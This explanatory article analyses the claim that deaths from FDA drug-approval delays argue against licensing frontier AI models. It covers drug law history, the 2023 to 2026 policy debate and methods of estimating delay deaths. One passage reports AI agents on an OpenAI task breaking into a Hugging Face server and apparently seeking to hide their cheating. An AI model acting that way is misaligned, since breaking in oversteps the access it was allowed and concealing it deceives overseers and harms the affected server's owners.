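# Deaths from delayed drug approval as an argument against AI regulation

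## The argument and the drug approval system behind it

In the United States, no company may sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. Some scientists and politicians want a similar rule for artificial intelligence (AI), under which developers would have to get a government body's approval before releasing their most capable models. Opponents say that the FDA kept useful drugs from dying patients while it waited for more proof, that thousands of people died as a result, and that an "FDA for AI" would do the same with AI.

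Their standard example is a class of heart medicines called beta-blockers, which block the receptors through which adrenaline drives the heart. The heart then beats more slowly and with less force, so it needs less oxygen. Doctors prescribe these drugs for high blood pressure, for angina (chest pain that occurs when the heart muscle is short of oxygen), and after a heart attack, to lower the risk of death or a second attack. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 newsletter post from Out of Control, argues that Americans waited three years longer than Europeans for propranolol, an early beta-blocker, then ten more years for its approval against high blood pressure, and that delays of this kind cause thousands of deaths a year.

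The post then describes the AIDS patients and activists who protested outside FDA headquarters in 1988, the slow start of COVID testing, and the years in which the agency kept personal genetic health tests off the market. It argues that a pre-approval regime would impose the same kind of barrier on AI, which can help to read scans, flag rare diseases and find weaknesses in software. The post also objects that approval favours large firms and that requiring it for tools that generate speech may breach the First Amendment. Neither of these objections depends on deaths from delayed drug approval. The post supports voluntary tests, technical standards and a quick government response to concrete threats.

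The drug half of this argument is decades older than the AI half. *Deadly Overcaution*, an article of about 1990 from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, starts from the question of how many patients died while the FDA was reviewing a drug that begins to save lives once it is approved.

### The four premises

Spelled out in full, the argument from drugs to AI needs four premises.

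1. Drug approval has cost more lives through delay than it has saved by keeping bad drugs off the market.
2. The cause lies in the regulator's incentives. Officials take the blame for a harmful drug that they let through, and hardly anyone blames them for a good drug that they held back. Nothing in this is special to medicines.
3. Government review of AI models before release would work in the same way.
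4. The benefits that such a review held back would be as real, and as large, as the benefits of the delayed drugs.

The claim about lives is a comparison between the people who died waiting for drug approval and the people whom the same caution protected, so establishing it requires some count of both.

The claim about incentives extends the argument beyond medicine. If beta-blockers came late because officials feared headlines and congressional hearings, an official with a veto over any other product might behave in much the same way. A delay caused by the years it takes to find out whether a drug causes tumours would be a poor guide to software. Ross Marchand, who directs an advocacy group called the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, applies the claim about incentives to AI in the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026). He writes that a cautious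 agency could refuse an AI service that would save patients because of a hunch that it might one day give bad information.

Out of Control makes a stronger claim about benefits than the argument requires. It claims that delaying a model could do more harm than delaying a treatment, because the delay could slow progress across the whole economy.

Someone can agree that the FDA was far too slow with heart drugs and still doubt that an AI regulator would be slow for the same reasons, or that its delays would do as much harm.

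### How a drug reaches the market

A company first tests a compound in the laboratory and in animals. These preclinical studies are usually small, but they must provide detailed information on dose and toxicity. Before testing the compound on people, the company files an investigational new drug application. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, the application must contain the animal data, information on manufacturing, plans for the proposed studies and the results of any earlier research in humans. The agency can stop a trial already under way if it becomes dissatisfied. It also gives advice on request, which developers need not follow, and its guidance documents promise them wide latitude in designing trials.

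Trials in people normally run in three phases.

- **Phase 1** looks for toxicity and side effects, usually in fewer than 100 healthy volunteers.
- **Phase 2** takes in several hundred people, split between a treatment group and a control group. It yields a first indication of whether the drug works and more data on safety, though MedShadow, a health information site, notes that such trials are too small to settle the question of benefit. About a third of the drugs that enter this phase go on to the next.
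- **Phase 3** involves 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years. Researchers compare the drug with a placebo, with existing treatments or with both, often at many sites, and look for effects that the smaller trials missed.

If the results are good enough, the company submits a new drug application, which by 1990 could run to more than 100,000 pages. FDA staff then decide whether the evidence shows that the drug is safe and that it works for the use the company wants to claim. According to the Merck Manual, a medical reference work, getting from early development to approval takes up to 10 years. Opponents of an FDA for AI often cite 10 to 15 years, a figure from the US National Academies of Sciences that counts from discovery. Monitoring, known as phase 4, continues after approval because trials miss some problems. Congress's audit office found that more than half of the drugs introduced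 from 1976 to 1985 had side effects that were discovered only after the drugs went on sale.

Where the time goes in this sequence matters to the argument about delay. In about 1990, the Competitive Enterprise Institute wrote that the trials behind an application took two to ten years and the FDA's review generally took two or three more. The FDA controls its own review, but its responsibility for the length of the trials is less clear. Even the Institute, which is hostile to the agency, grants that much of the testing would take place without any regulation.

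### The laws of 1938 and 1962

Until 1938, no US federal law required a company to test a medicine for safety before selling it. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 dealt with labels, according to a short history of the Food and Drug Administration by the AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy.

In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chief chemist had dissolved the powder in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and added raspberry flavouring. The company checked the mixture's appearance, flavour and smell, but not its toxicity. The drug killed about 107 people, including children. The law was so weak that Massengill paid only a small fine, for calling the product an "elixir" when it contained no alcohol. The next year Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required manufacturers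 to submit evidence of safety to the FDA before selling a drug. Supporters of AI approval cite this episode too. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* retells it, with a bereaved mother's letter to President Roosevelt, as the scandal that produced the modern agency.

The 1938 Act gave the FDA a weak veto. An application was approved automatically if the agency did not act by the deadline, and most were approved this way. The agency could delay an application 60 days at a time by asking for more information.

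Thalidomide, a sedative, went on sale in Germany in 1957 and eventually in more than 40 countries, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In 1960 the American firm Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had just joined the FDA, reviewed the application and found that the company had sent testimonials in place of scientific studies. She asked for more data every 60 days for over a year. When a letter in the *British Medical Journal* linked the drug to nerve damage, she asked about that too and demanded evidence that it would not harm a fetus. In November 1961 doctors in Europe connected thalidomide with severe birth defects, which affected thousands of children. Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. It had already given "experimental" tablets to tens of thousands of American patients,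 and investigators confirmed 17 malformed births in the United States.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been working for more than two years on a bill against high drug prices and misleading advertising, with little support. Thalidomide changed that within months. President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris amendments in October 1962. They made three changes that bear on the later argument:

- A manufacturer now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.
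- Automatic approval ended. An application failed unless the FDA made a positive finding in its favour.
- Trials in humans needed the agency's clearance in advance.

The amendments also required patients' consent to trials, reports of adverse reactions, and disclosure of side effects in advertisements. The FDA reviewed the drugs already on the market and removed hundreds.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a critic of the agency, points out that the problem with thalidomide was safety and that the agency's 1938 powers had been enough to keep the drug off the market, yet Congress responded by requiring proof of efficacy. This criticism applies less well to Congress's decision to end automatic approval, because under the old rule the drug would have gone on sale if Kelsey had missed a deadline.

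In the critics' account, given in the same article, the average review time for a new drug application rose from seven months in 1962 to thirty in 1967, and was still above 32 months at the end of the 1980s. These figures predate two reforms. In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies to fund its work, and the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 expanded the faster routes to approval, in some cases allowing observational studies in place of full trials.

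### Terms

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, calls this kind of system **approval regulation**. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) defines it by two powers. The regulator can compel a firm to run experiments on a product before sale, and it can veto the product's entry to the market or withdraw it later. Many authorities hold some kind of veto, but under approval regulation the regulator decides on evidence that it has required the firm to produce. Some professional licences work this way, because applicants must first pass examinations. By this definition the FDA had a weak form of approval regulation from 1938 and a full one from 1962.

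**Drug lag** is how much later a medicine reaches patients in one country than in another, or than it could have. Critics of the FDA have usually measured it by comparing the United States with Britain. Among drugs that reached both countries, those introduced from 1962 to 1965 came to the United States six months earlier on average, while those introduced from 1966 to 1971 came to Britain 15 months earlier.

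**Drug loss** refers to medicines that nobody develops because approval costs too much. It is harder to observe than delay, because a drug that never existed has no launch date abroad. The evidence has to come from totals, such as the number of new American drugs entering human trials. In the late 1970s that number fell to half the rate of the previous decade, but such a fall can have several causes.

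A regulator with a veto can make two mistakes. **Wrongful approval** lets a harmful product through, as Canada did with thalidomide. **Wrongful delay** holds back a beneficial one, as critics say happened with beta-blockers. Many writers call these Type I and Type II errors, but they disagree on which is which, so the plain names are safer. Critics call the uncounted people who died because a product was delayed the **invisible graveyard**. Thalidomide injured newborn children, while beta-blockers mostly help older adults, so the number of victims alone is a poor comparison. Counting **life-years**, each of which is one year of life gained or lost by one person, accounts for the difference in age.

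### What an FDA-style rule for AI would mean

A **frontier model** is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. **Pre-release review** is any testing or government examination of a model before release, whether or not it can block the release. **Licensing** is the strict version, in which releasing a model without permission is illegal. Licensing based on mandatory tests is what most people mean by an FDA for AI, and it is the only version that would match what Carpenter calls approval regulation.

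In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, said companies should have to convince a federal regulator that a model is safe before the public can use it, according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*. He said drug makers do about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA, and that a similar process "seems like the very least we should have for AI". A proposal by Markus Anderljung and his co-authors, quoted by the AI Now Institute, suggests requiring a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and potentially to develop one. A development licence would apply at an earlier stage than drug law does, since a drug company needs no permission to make a new compound and test it on animals.

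Hinton spoke of proof of safety, as did Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council. In May 2026 Hassett talked of releasing models once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Neither asked developers to prove that a model is useful. A rule in those words would require proof of safety, as the 1938 Act did, but not proof of efficacy, which Congress added for drugs in 1962.

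Supporters of licensing worry most about **correlated harm**, in which one cause hurts many people at once, so separate cases do not average out. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece from October 2026, gives a legal reason for acting in advance. Liability, insurance and compensation funds all depend on someone being able to pay for the damage afterwards, and nobody could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that some developers themselves describe.

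The United States has no licensing law for frontier models. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement that gives the government up to 30 days to review a model before its public release, as the lawyers Hayes, Jolson and colleagues explain in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The order disclaims any licensing regime, but Londoño (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* that the arrangement has become one in practice. When the AI company Anthropic widened access to two of its models, the White House invoked export controls, and the company shut the models down until it had negotiated their return.

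## How opponents of AI rules have used the drug record, 2023–2026

The idea of reviewing AI models as the FDA reviews medicines had reached Congress three years before that executive order, at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on AI rules on 16 May 2023. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away (Wheeler 2023). Gary Marcus, a researcher and critic of the AI industry, wanted the government to license AI much as the FDA approves drugs, according to Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, published the same day. Despite the headline, Altman endorsed a comparison with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses power plants.

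### The first replies

Ronald Bailey opposes the whole idea in his article for Reason, a libertarian magazine. He discusses drugs in two sentences. In the first, he blames the FDA for the 12 to 15 years that a new drug needs to get from the laboratory to a patient, although that time includes the companies' own research and trials. In the second, he claims that delayed approvals cause more deaths than quick approvals of drugs that companies later have to withdraw, but he gives no figure for either group of deaths. He makes a parallel claim about nuclear power, where he thinks overregulation led to more deaths from pollution and accidents.

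Two weeks later, after Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had also come out for licensing, Reason returned to the subject. *How To Restrain the A.I. Regulators* (2023) traces the caution of both the FDA and the nuclear commission to officials' fear of blame. The commission, for example, can't be blamed for an accident at a plant it never licensed. The article gives no death toll. It predicts that an AI agency would behave like the other two, and it recommends voluntary codes, insurance, outside accreditation and an expert advisory board instead.

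*The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023) is a reply by Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Despite the title, drug delays play no part in it. Thierer and Chilson argue that AI has uses in every industry, so no single agency could have the expertise to judge them all, and an agency that tried would end up regulating the entire economy. They expect the leading companies to shape the rules to suit themselves. They add that developers update their systems weekly or daily, so many audits would be out of date before they were finished. They mention the FDA favorably, as one of several agencies that can already order unsafe products off the market.

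Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He cites no evidence about drugs. He says that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, and his example of harmful precaution is the failure to build nuclear power plants. The deaths he describes would result from AI never being built, so the nearest parallel in medicine is drug loss.

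In early 2024, the FDA comparison again appeared in a headline but contributed little to the argument. In *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*, Katherine Mangu-Ward (2024), Reason's editor in chief, argued that even the leading experts disagree about where AI is going and that politicians will not do better. She shared Thierer and Chilson's worry that large companies would write the rules, but did not mention anyone who had died waiting for a drug.

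In the first round of the debate, opponents of licensing used the FDA mainly as an example of a slow and cautious agency. Bailey said that its delays had killed more people than hasty approvals would have, but he did not try to support the claim.

### Hassett's remark and the White House's retreat

The argument revived in May 2026, when a proposal for an FDA-style rule came from inside an administration that had campaigned against AI regulation. In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave selected partners access so they could repair their software first.

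In early May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a system for vetting new models. On 5 May Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements. The next day, on Fox Business, Kevin Hassett made his comparison with an FDA drug.

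Hassett's wording was less definite than the headlines that followed. In the longer quotation in Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* (2026), he said the White House was "studying possibly" an order and spoke of future models that could "create vulnerabilities". His concern was therefore computer security, and he did not describe a test for every use of AI. He added that the government was having Mythos tested "left and right" so that it would not harm American businesses or the government. He used the FDA as an example of an agency that requires proof and did not mention how long its reviews take.

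Some officials wanted a light touch, while others wanted to vet new models aggressively or make review a condition of government contracts (Mitchell 2026, *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of weighing innovation against safety.

Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then published a rare post on X. She called Trump the most "forward leaning president on innovation in American history" and said that his administration would empower innovators, "not bureaucracy". She did not mention the FDA. Raw Story's *Top White House official forced to clean up mess* (2026), relaying Politico's reporting, describes nearly a day of anxiety in the technology industry before her post. One senior lobbyist complained afterwards that there was still "no clarity".

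David Sacks gave a different reason for opposing Hassett. Sacks had stepped down as the White House's AI and crypto czar in March but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. According to Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, he told Fox Business that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months. He wanted the government to strengthen American computer systems and leave American AI companies alone.

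Trump called off the signing of an AI executive order on 21 May, the day he was due to sign it. The draft was voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing, but it would have given the government access to new models for 90 days before launch. Trump said that the United States was leading China and that the order "could have been a blocker". Görgen, citing the Washington Post, writes that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks had each spoken with Trump in the hours before. Kahn (2026) gives the same explanation in the headline *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*.

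Trump signed the revised order on 2 June, with the review period cut from 90 days to 30. Sacks welcomed it on X the same day. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) quotes him as saying that the order "expressly forbids" a licensing regime, though he acknowledged the concern that it "could morph into an 'FDA for AI'". He liked the shorter period because companies could now take part without delaying their releases, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). Six days later he warned on television that an FDA for AI could make the United States lose its race with China. Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026) reports that he put the American lead at six to nine months, so that "every month counts".

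Like the critics of the FDA, Sacks objected to delay, but he measured the harm in months of lead over China and did not base his argument on patients. These accounts attribute the change in the order to competition with China, pressure from technology executives and divisions among officials, and none credits the drug record. CSIS thinks the shorter review period was probably a compromise between people worried about security and people sympathetic to the industry.

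### Two essays against an FDA for AI

Opinion pieces published at the same time did feature the drug record prominently. Ross Marchand's article in the Washington Examiner came out on 6 May, the day of Hassett's remark, and responded to the New York Times report of a possible government veto. The article relies on recent cases and does not mention beta-blockers.

Marchand starts by comparing drug approvals with the number of drugs in testing. The FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2024 and 46 in 2025, about as many as ten years earlier, while the number of experimental drugs in testing each year rose from around 11,000 before the COVID pandemic to more than 14,000 from 2022 onward. He attributes this to the agency delaying decisions. But the final phase of trials alone can last four years, so few of the drugs that entered testing in 2022 could have been ready for a decision by 2025. The comparison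 also doesn't account for how many of the extra drugs worked.

His most specific figure comes from Allysia Finley of the Wall Street Journal, who wrote that a melanoma treatment from Replimune Group, which the FDA had rejected, "could save 2,500 lives each year". She also cited a gene therapy for Huntington's disease that slowed the illness by 75 per cent in a trial. The 2,500 figure is a forecast that assumes the melanoma treatment works as well as its supporters hope. The FDA had to judge how well it works, so the forecast cannot show that the agency judged wrongly.

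Marchand repeats Finley's complaint that the FDA under Commissioner Marty Makary rejected drugs arbitrarily after reversing its earlier guidance. Arbitrary decisions are a different fault from a steady preference for delay. A new AI agency could avoid bad leadership, at least for a time, but would find it much harder to escape a bias built into the job. To argue that regulators have such a bias, Marchand cites Henry Miller and David Henderson of the Hoover Institution, who wrote in 2007 that a regulator "unfamiliar with a new technology is a fearful regulator". In their view, such an official applies old methods to new products, slows every stage of testing and demands unnecessary studies as protection against blame. Marchand also expects an AI agency to refuse systems that give professional advice, for fear of upsetting occupational licensing boards.

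*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, the essay that opens with beta-blockers, appeared in Neil Chilson's newsletter, Out of Control, after Wiles's post, which it quotes. The essay refers to the 2023 R Street article as something "we wrote", which suggests that he wrote it. Reason lists him as head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission. The R Street article argued about expertise and industry influence, while the essay, three years later, begins with patient deaths.

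He attributes thousands of deaths a year to the delay of beta-blockers, citing "experts" he does not name in the sentence. He also estimates that FDA delays in general cause tens of thousands of deaths per decade, with a total over time that "plausibly reaches far higher". The two figures do not fit together well. If delaying one class of heart drugs caused thousands of deaths a year for ten years, that alone would account for the tens of thousands he attributes to all FDA delays in a decade. Either the beta-blocker years were exceptionally bad or one of the figures is wrong.

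Chilson then attributes the deaths to officials' fear of blame, as Reason did in 2023. He also cites Trump's criticism of the FDA as "slow and burdensome" to argue against the proposal from Trump's adviser.

He compares the 10 to 15 years that a drug takes to develop with the life of AI models, which "often come and go in just 10-15 months". The comparison exaggerates, because nobody in the White House had suggested anything close to 10 years for AI, and the draft order allowed 90 days. Still, 90 days is between a fifth and a third of the life of a model that lasts 10 to 15 months, so the worry about speed does not depend on the exaggeration. The 30 days in the final order would be a tenth at most.

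Near the end, Chilson asks that any safety evaluation count the benefits a delay postpones, including earlier diagnoses, better-protected hospitals and new drugs, but he does not count them himself.

Some of the people who made these arguments were already campaigning to speed up drug approval. Marchand cites a report by his own organisation, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, on medicines that it believes the FDA has handled too cautiously. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, attacked government regulation of AI on CNBC the day before Hassett's remark (Schorr, 2026, *‘Killed Millions of People!’ Palantir Co-Founder Paints ‘Terrifying’ Picture of AI Regulation*). In *Engineering Faster Cures at the FDA*, Lonsdale had also promoted a plan by Chilson's institute and a partner to raise $4 million and place 15 to 20 engineers and other specialists inside the agency. He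 wrote there that every delay means a patient waits longer for treatment.

### Measure, mechanism and illustration

Writers who bring up the FDA against AI rules use it in three ways, and each needs different evidence.

Some opponents of AI rules use the number of people who died waiting for medicines to estimate how many would suffer from delayed AI. This requires an accurate count and a way to convert deaths per year of drug delay into deaths per month of AI delay. None of these writers offers such a conversion.

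Others use the deaths as proof that regulators are biased toward delay because they are blamed more for approving something harmful than for approving something late. This argument depends less on the exact toll than on whether fear of blame caused the delay. A death toll cannot establish that, because people also die during necessary trials. The argument also requires evidence that AI officials would feel the same fear. When Hassett floated a review policy in May 2026, most of the visible pressure was against review, and it came within a day. That is weak evidence either way, since the policy was only a suggestion and no official had yet refused a particular model.

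The third use is **illustration**. In an article for RealClearMarkets, David McGarry of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance calls the FDA "the epitome of safety-ism" and compares using it as a model for AI policy to using Wile E. Coyote as a model for pranksters. He argues that the June order is vague, and that companies may not feel free to decline a "voluntary" review when the government is also their customer. He cites no deaths, and his argument does not depend on estimates of deaths from drug delay.

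| Text | What it takes from the FDA's history | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Reason, 16 May 2023 | Delay kills more people than haste; no figures | Measure |
| Reason, two weeks later | Officials take the blame only for harmful approvals | Mechanism |
| R Street Institute, 2023 | Power to recall unsafe products | None against AI rules |
| Andreessen, 2023 | Nothing; the example is nuclear power | None |
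| Mangu-Ward, 2024 | The name, as a model that senators cited | Illustration |
| Washington Examiner, May 2026 | Recent rejections, one forecast of lives, fearful regulators | Mechanism, with one measure |
| Out of Control, May 2026 | Two death tolls and the pattern of blame | Measure and mechanism |
| RealClearMarkets, June 2026 | Reputation for excessive caution | Illustration |

Other opponents rejected the comparison altogether. Daniel Lyons (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that an FDA for AI would fail because AI models are not drugs. A drug's risks are "bounded and measurable" because its chemical properties are fixed, whereas a language model can respond to an almost unlimited range of inputs and its developers cannot predict all its errors. Lyons concludes that a government certificate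 of safety would give false reassurance, and he prefers to rely on companies' own testing, as with Mythos, and on lawsuits after harm occurs.

If AI models are so unlike medicines that the FDA's tests cannot work on them, the number of people who died waiting for medicines is weak evidence of the harm of waiting for a model. Chilson uses the argument from drug deaths and says of AI models that "these aren't pills" in the same essay. The two points are consistent if he relies on the mechanism behind the delays, which is a claim about officials and does not depend on what they are approving. They are harder to reconcile if he relies on the death tolls, which depend on what the product does for the people waiting.

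### The summer incidents and the September call to slow down

In the summer the government held up AI models, which gave critics a real delay to assess. Anthropic's Claude Fable was unavailable for weeks because of the export controls, and OpenAI put off its release of GPT-5.6 after a reported request from the White House. Londoño describes the damage as disruption to AI companies and to businesses around the world that depended on the models. He does not estimate any harm to patients. He cites the FDA as an agency that has imposed extra reviews on drugs for political reasons, and he fears that an AI regulator would punish companies out of favour with the government. He concedes, however, that the FDA follows an established process, decides on technical grounds and answers to Congress, and he considers the White House's informal approach worse by that standard.

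Security incidents strengthened the case for AI rules. In one, a group of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) working on a task for OpenAI broke into a server belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents also appeared to look for ways to hide that they had cheated, according to Financial Express' *'Same as pharma'* (2026). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the advance of its most capable models, and Altman backed him.

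In an opinion piece in Townhall, a conservative outlet, the author answered Amodei by arguing that a slowdown could lead to missed findings and late diagnoses, and that holding back all medical AI could do real harm. The author cites a study that found a quarter of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm in a single month, 43 per cent of it preventable, but does not mention beta-blockers or any other delayed drug. The author infers the harm of waiting directly from the benefits of medical AI, so the case depends on how good those benefits are.

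The main examples in the Townhall piece are medical devices that use AI and have FDA authorisation. It counts 1,614 of them, including a tool that recognises heart attacks the usual criteria miss. These examples are awkward for an opponent of approval regulation because the devices reached patients through the FDA, which other opponents of AI rules hold up as a warning. They are also specialised tools, whereas Amodei was talking about the most capable models, a distinction the piece itself emphasises. Its better evidence is an OpenAI case study in which researchers used general-purpose frontier models to look for new antibiotics. A slowdown aimed at frontier models could affect that kind of work.

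An article in The Progressive, a left-leaning magazine, supports Amodei's call and also argues on behalf of patients. Its author wants a federal framework for AI in health care and writes that Washington should "stop making patients wait" for it. To illustrate one of the dangers, the author cites a 2026 study in which a language model rated 52 per cent of medical emergencies as less urgent than they were. In this argument, patients are waiting for protection, and the harm comes from products already on sale.

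Financial Express also connects the Hugging Face break-in with Hinton's call for an FDA-style process, and reports that he had spoken at a closed-door congressional briefing shortly before. Hinton sees the expense of drug approval as a point in its favor, whereas critics of the FDA blame that expense for drugs that never reach patients.

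## How deaths from drug delay are estimated

Neil Chilson did not show how he arrived at tens of thousands of deaths per decade from FDA delays. Estimates of this kind nearly all come from one multiplication:

deaths from delay = lives the drug saves per year at full use × years of delay × share of patients who would have received it

Dale Gieringer, a policy consultant at Stanford University, gave the simplest method in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985). He assumed that if a new drug saves 1,000 lives a year, a one-year delay leads to 1,000 deaths. He called this a simplification that needs qualification in many cases.

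Sam Kazman, who wrote the Competitive Enterprise Institute's article on the FDA's "deadly overcaution", applied the same method to the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase. About 700,000 Americans entered hospital with a heart attack each year, and 9 per cent of them, or 63,000, died there. Streptokinase had cut such deaths by 18 per cent, or about 11,000 a year. The FDA took two years to approve this use of the drug, so Kazman estimated that the delay caused 22,000 deaths.

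### The evidence behind each number

The number of lives a drug saves per year should come from a trial that measured deaths. Kazman had one for streptokinase, but he didn't cite one for misoprostol, which prevents the stomach ulcers that aspirin and similar painkillers cause. The FDA estimated that these ulcers killed 10,000 to 20,000 people a year. Kazman assumed that misoprostol would prevent 94 per cent of those deaths, and calculated that it would have saved 8,000 to 15,000 lives during the FDA's nine-and-a-half-month review. He based the 94 per cent on a reported fifteenfold reduction in ulcers, but gave no evidence that deaths would fall as steeply.

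Gieringer's article has a weaker example. He supposed that vitamin and mineral supplements might cut the risk of cancer by 10 per cent, and that 10 per cent of the population might take them if the law let manufacturers advertise the benefit. He calculated that this would save 3,500 lives a year, although he admitted the evidence was "far from certain".

The estimate also depends on what patients take while they wait. If an older drug already prevents most of the deaths, the new one saves fewer people than a comparison with no treatment implies. It saves more if what they take instead is harmful. *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, relays the economist Casey Mulligan's point that people who can't get a delayed product turn to substitutes, which may be unsafe and untested.

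To measure the delay, an estimator has to choose a date when patients could have had the drug. Kazman counted from the company's application for approval, because the FDA was clearly responsible for the wait after that. When the FDA approved misoprostol in December 1988, the drug was already on sale in 43 other countries, in some of them since 1985. Counting from its first launch abroad would have given a delay of at least three years and an estimate of roughly 28,000 to 56,000 deaths.

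Kazman conceded that misoprostol had not reached everyone who could benefit in its first months on sale, and might never do so. He replied that without the review, the drug would have reached each level of use nine and a half months sooner. This is a good answer to the worry about slow early sales, because the delay eventually removes nine and a half months of use at the drug's final level. But Kazman calculated his figures as if every eligible patient would eventually take the drug. If only a quarter of them ever did, his estimate would fall to between 2,000 and 4,000 deaths.

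He also assumes in his reply that adoption starts with approval. Drugs for high blood pressure came into use in the 1950s, yet a survey in 1960–62 found that only 11.9 per cent of Americans with the condition had it under control. After a public education campaign in the early 1970s, the share reached 45 per cent or more. Approving those drugs a year earlier might have changed little if wide use depended on the campaign. Gieringer acknowledged this, though he thought FDA limits on what companies could claim had made the problem worse.

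### Choosing the drugs afterwards

Kazman chose drugs that everyone knew, by the time he wrote, to be valuable. An official reading the application did not know that.

Kazman's article contains a case that shows the difficulty. In 1985 the National Heart, Lung and Blood Institute stopped a trial comparing streptokinase with TPA, a newer clot-dissolving drug, because TPA looked so much better that the researchers thought it unethical to withhold it from any patients. In May 1987 an FDA advisory committee nevertheless voted against TPA. The committee accepted that it dissolved clots but wanted proof that patients lived longer, and it worried about strokes among those who had taken it. The FDA approved TPA that November. In March 1990 newspapers reported a study in which streptokinase had worked as well as TPA. Kazman mentions this in a footnote and concludes that a federal agency should not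 settle such questions. The study also means that a death toll calculated from the early results, by comparing TPA with streptokinase, would have included deaths that TPA might not have prevented.

Kazman proposed that the government publish an estimate of the deaths caused by delay each time it approves an important drug. This would stop critics from picking the most striking cases. But it would leave out the drugs that the FDA rejected or that companies dropped after poor trial results, which are the ones caution protects people from.

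*Life Years Lost Due to Regulatory and Reimbursement Delays*, a recent study of cancer drugs in England, Scotland and France, measures delay from the date a journal publishes a drug's main trial, which excludes the time before there was public proof that the drug worked. It measures the loss in years of survival. But the delay also includes the time taken to decide whether the health service will pay, which an approval agency does not control, and the study covers only drugs that health services eventually agreed to fund.

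### Comparing the United States with Britain

Starting in 1973, William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, measured delay by comparing when new drugs went on sale in the United States and Britain. The 15-month British lead of the late 1960s comes from this kind of comparison. He and Louis Lasagna also counted the drugs that reached only one of the two countries from 1962 to 1971. Of these 98 drugs, 77 were available only in Britain.

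The Competitive Enterprise Institute reports that Kaitin, Lasagna and two co-authors repeated the comparison for 1977 to 1987. Of 204 new drugs that reached the American market in those years, 114 were already on sale in Britain, on average for more than five years. Of the 186 that reached the British market, 41 were already on sale in the United States, on average for two and a half years. The gap was widest for heart, lung, nervous-system and cancer drugs. Companies withdrew slightly different numbers of drugs for safety reasons in the two countries, but the researchers thought the difference was too small to show that delay had protected Americans.

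Converting these counts of drugs and months into deaths requires establishing how many lives each drug saved, and most new drugs save none. Sales abroad don't prove that a drug is beneficial. In 1982 the FDA approved the arthritis drug Oraflex on a fast track, relying partly on foreign data, and the company soon had to withdraw it. According to Gieringer, it killed 11 Americans and about 60 Britons.

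The choice of Britain as the comparison also affects the estimate. Kazman defended it by arguing that British scientific and medical standards were comparable to American ones. Congress's audit office found that approval times were 6 to 18 months shorter than in the United States in four of the five foreign countries it examined. Other comparisons put the FDA ahead. Between 2006 and 2021, Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico approved cancer drugs about two years after the FDA, and Colombia three years after, according to Think Global Health's *The Economics of Lung Cancer and Drug Delays in Latin America*. Using the FDA as the benchmark, it estimates that late access in the five countries led to 8,694 deaths and the loss of 114,477 life-years, or about 13 years per death.

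When Wardell and Lasagna published their findings, FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt conceded that there was a drug lag, meaning that American patients waited longer for drugs, according to Time's *The Drug Lag*, although the report had few supporters at the agency. Wardell's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* reports that by the end of the 1970s the average application took 34 months to approve, against a legal limit of six.

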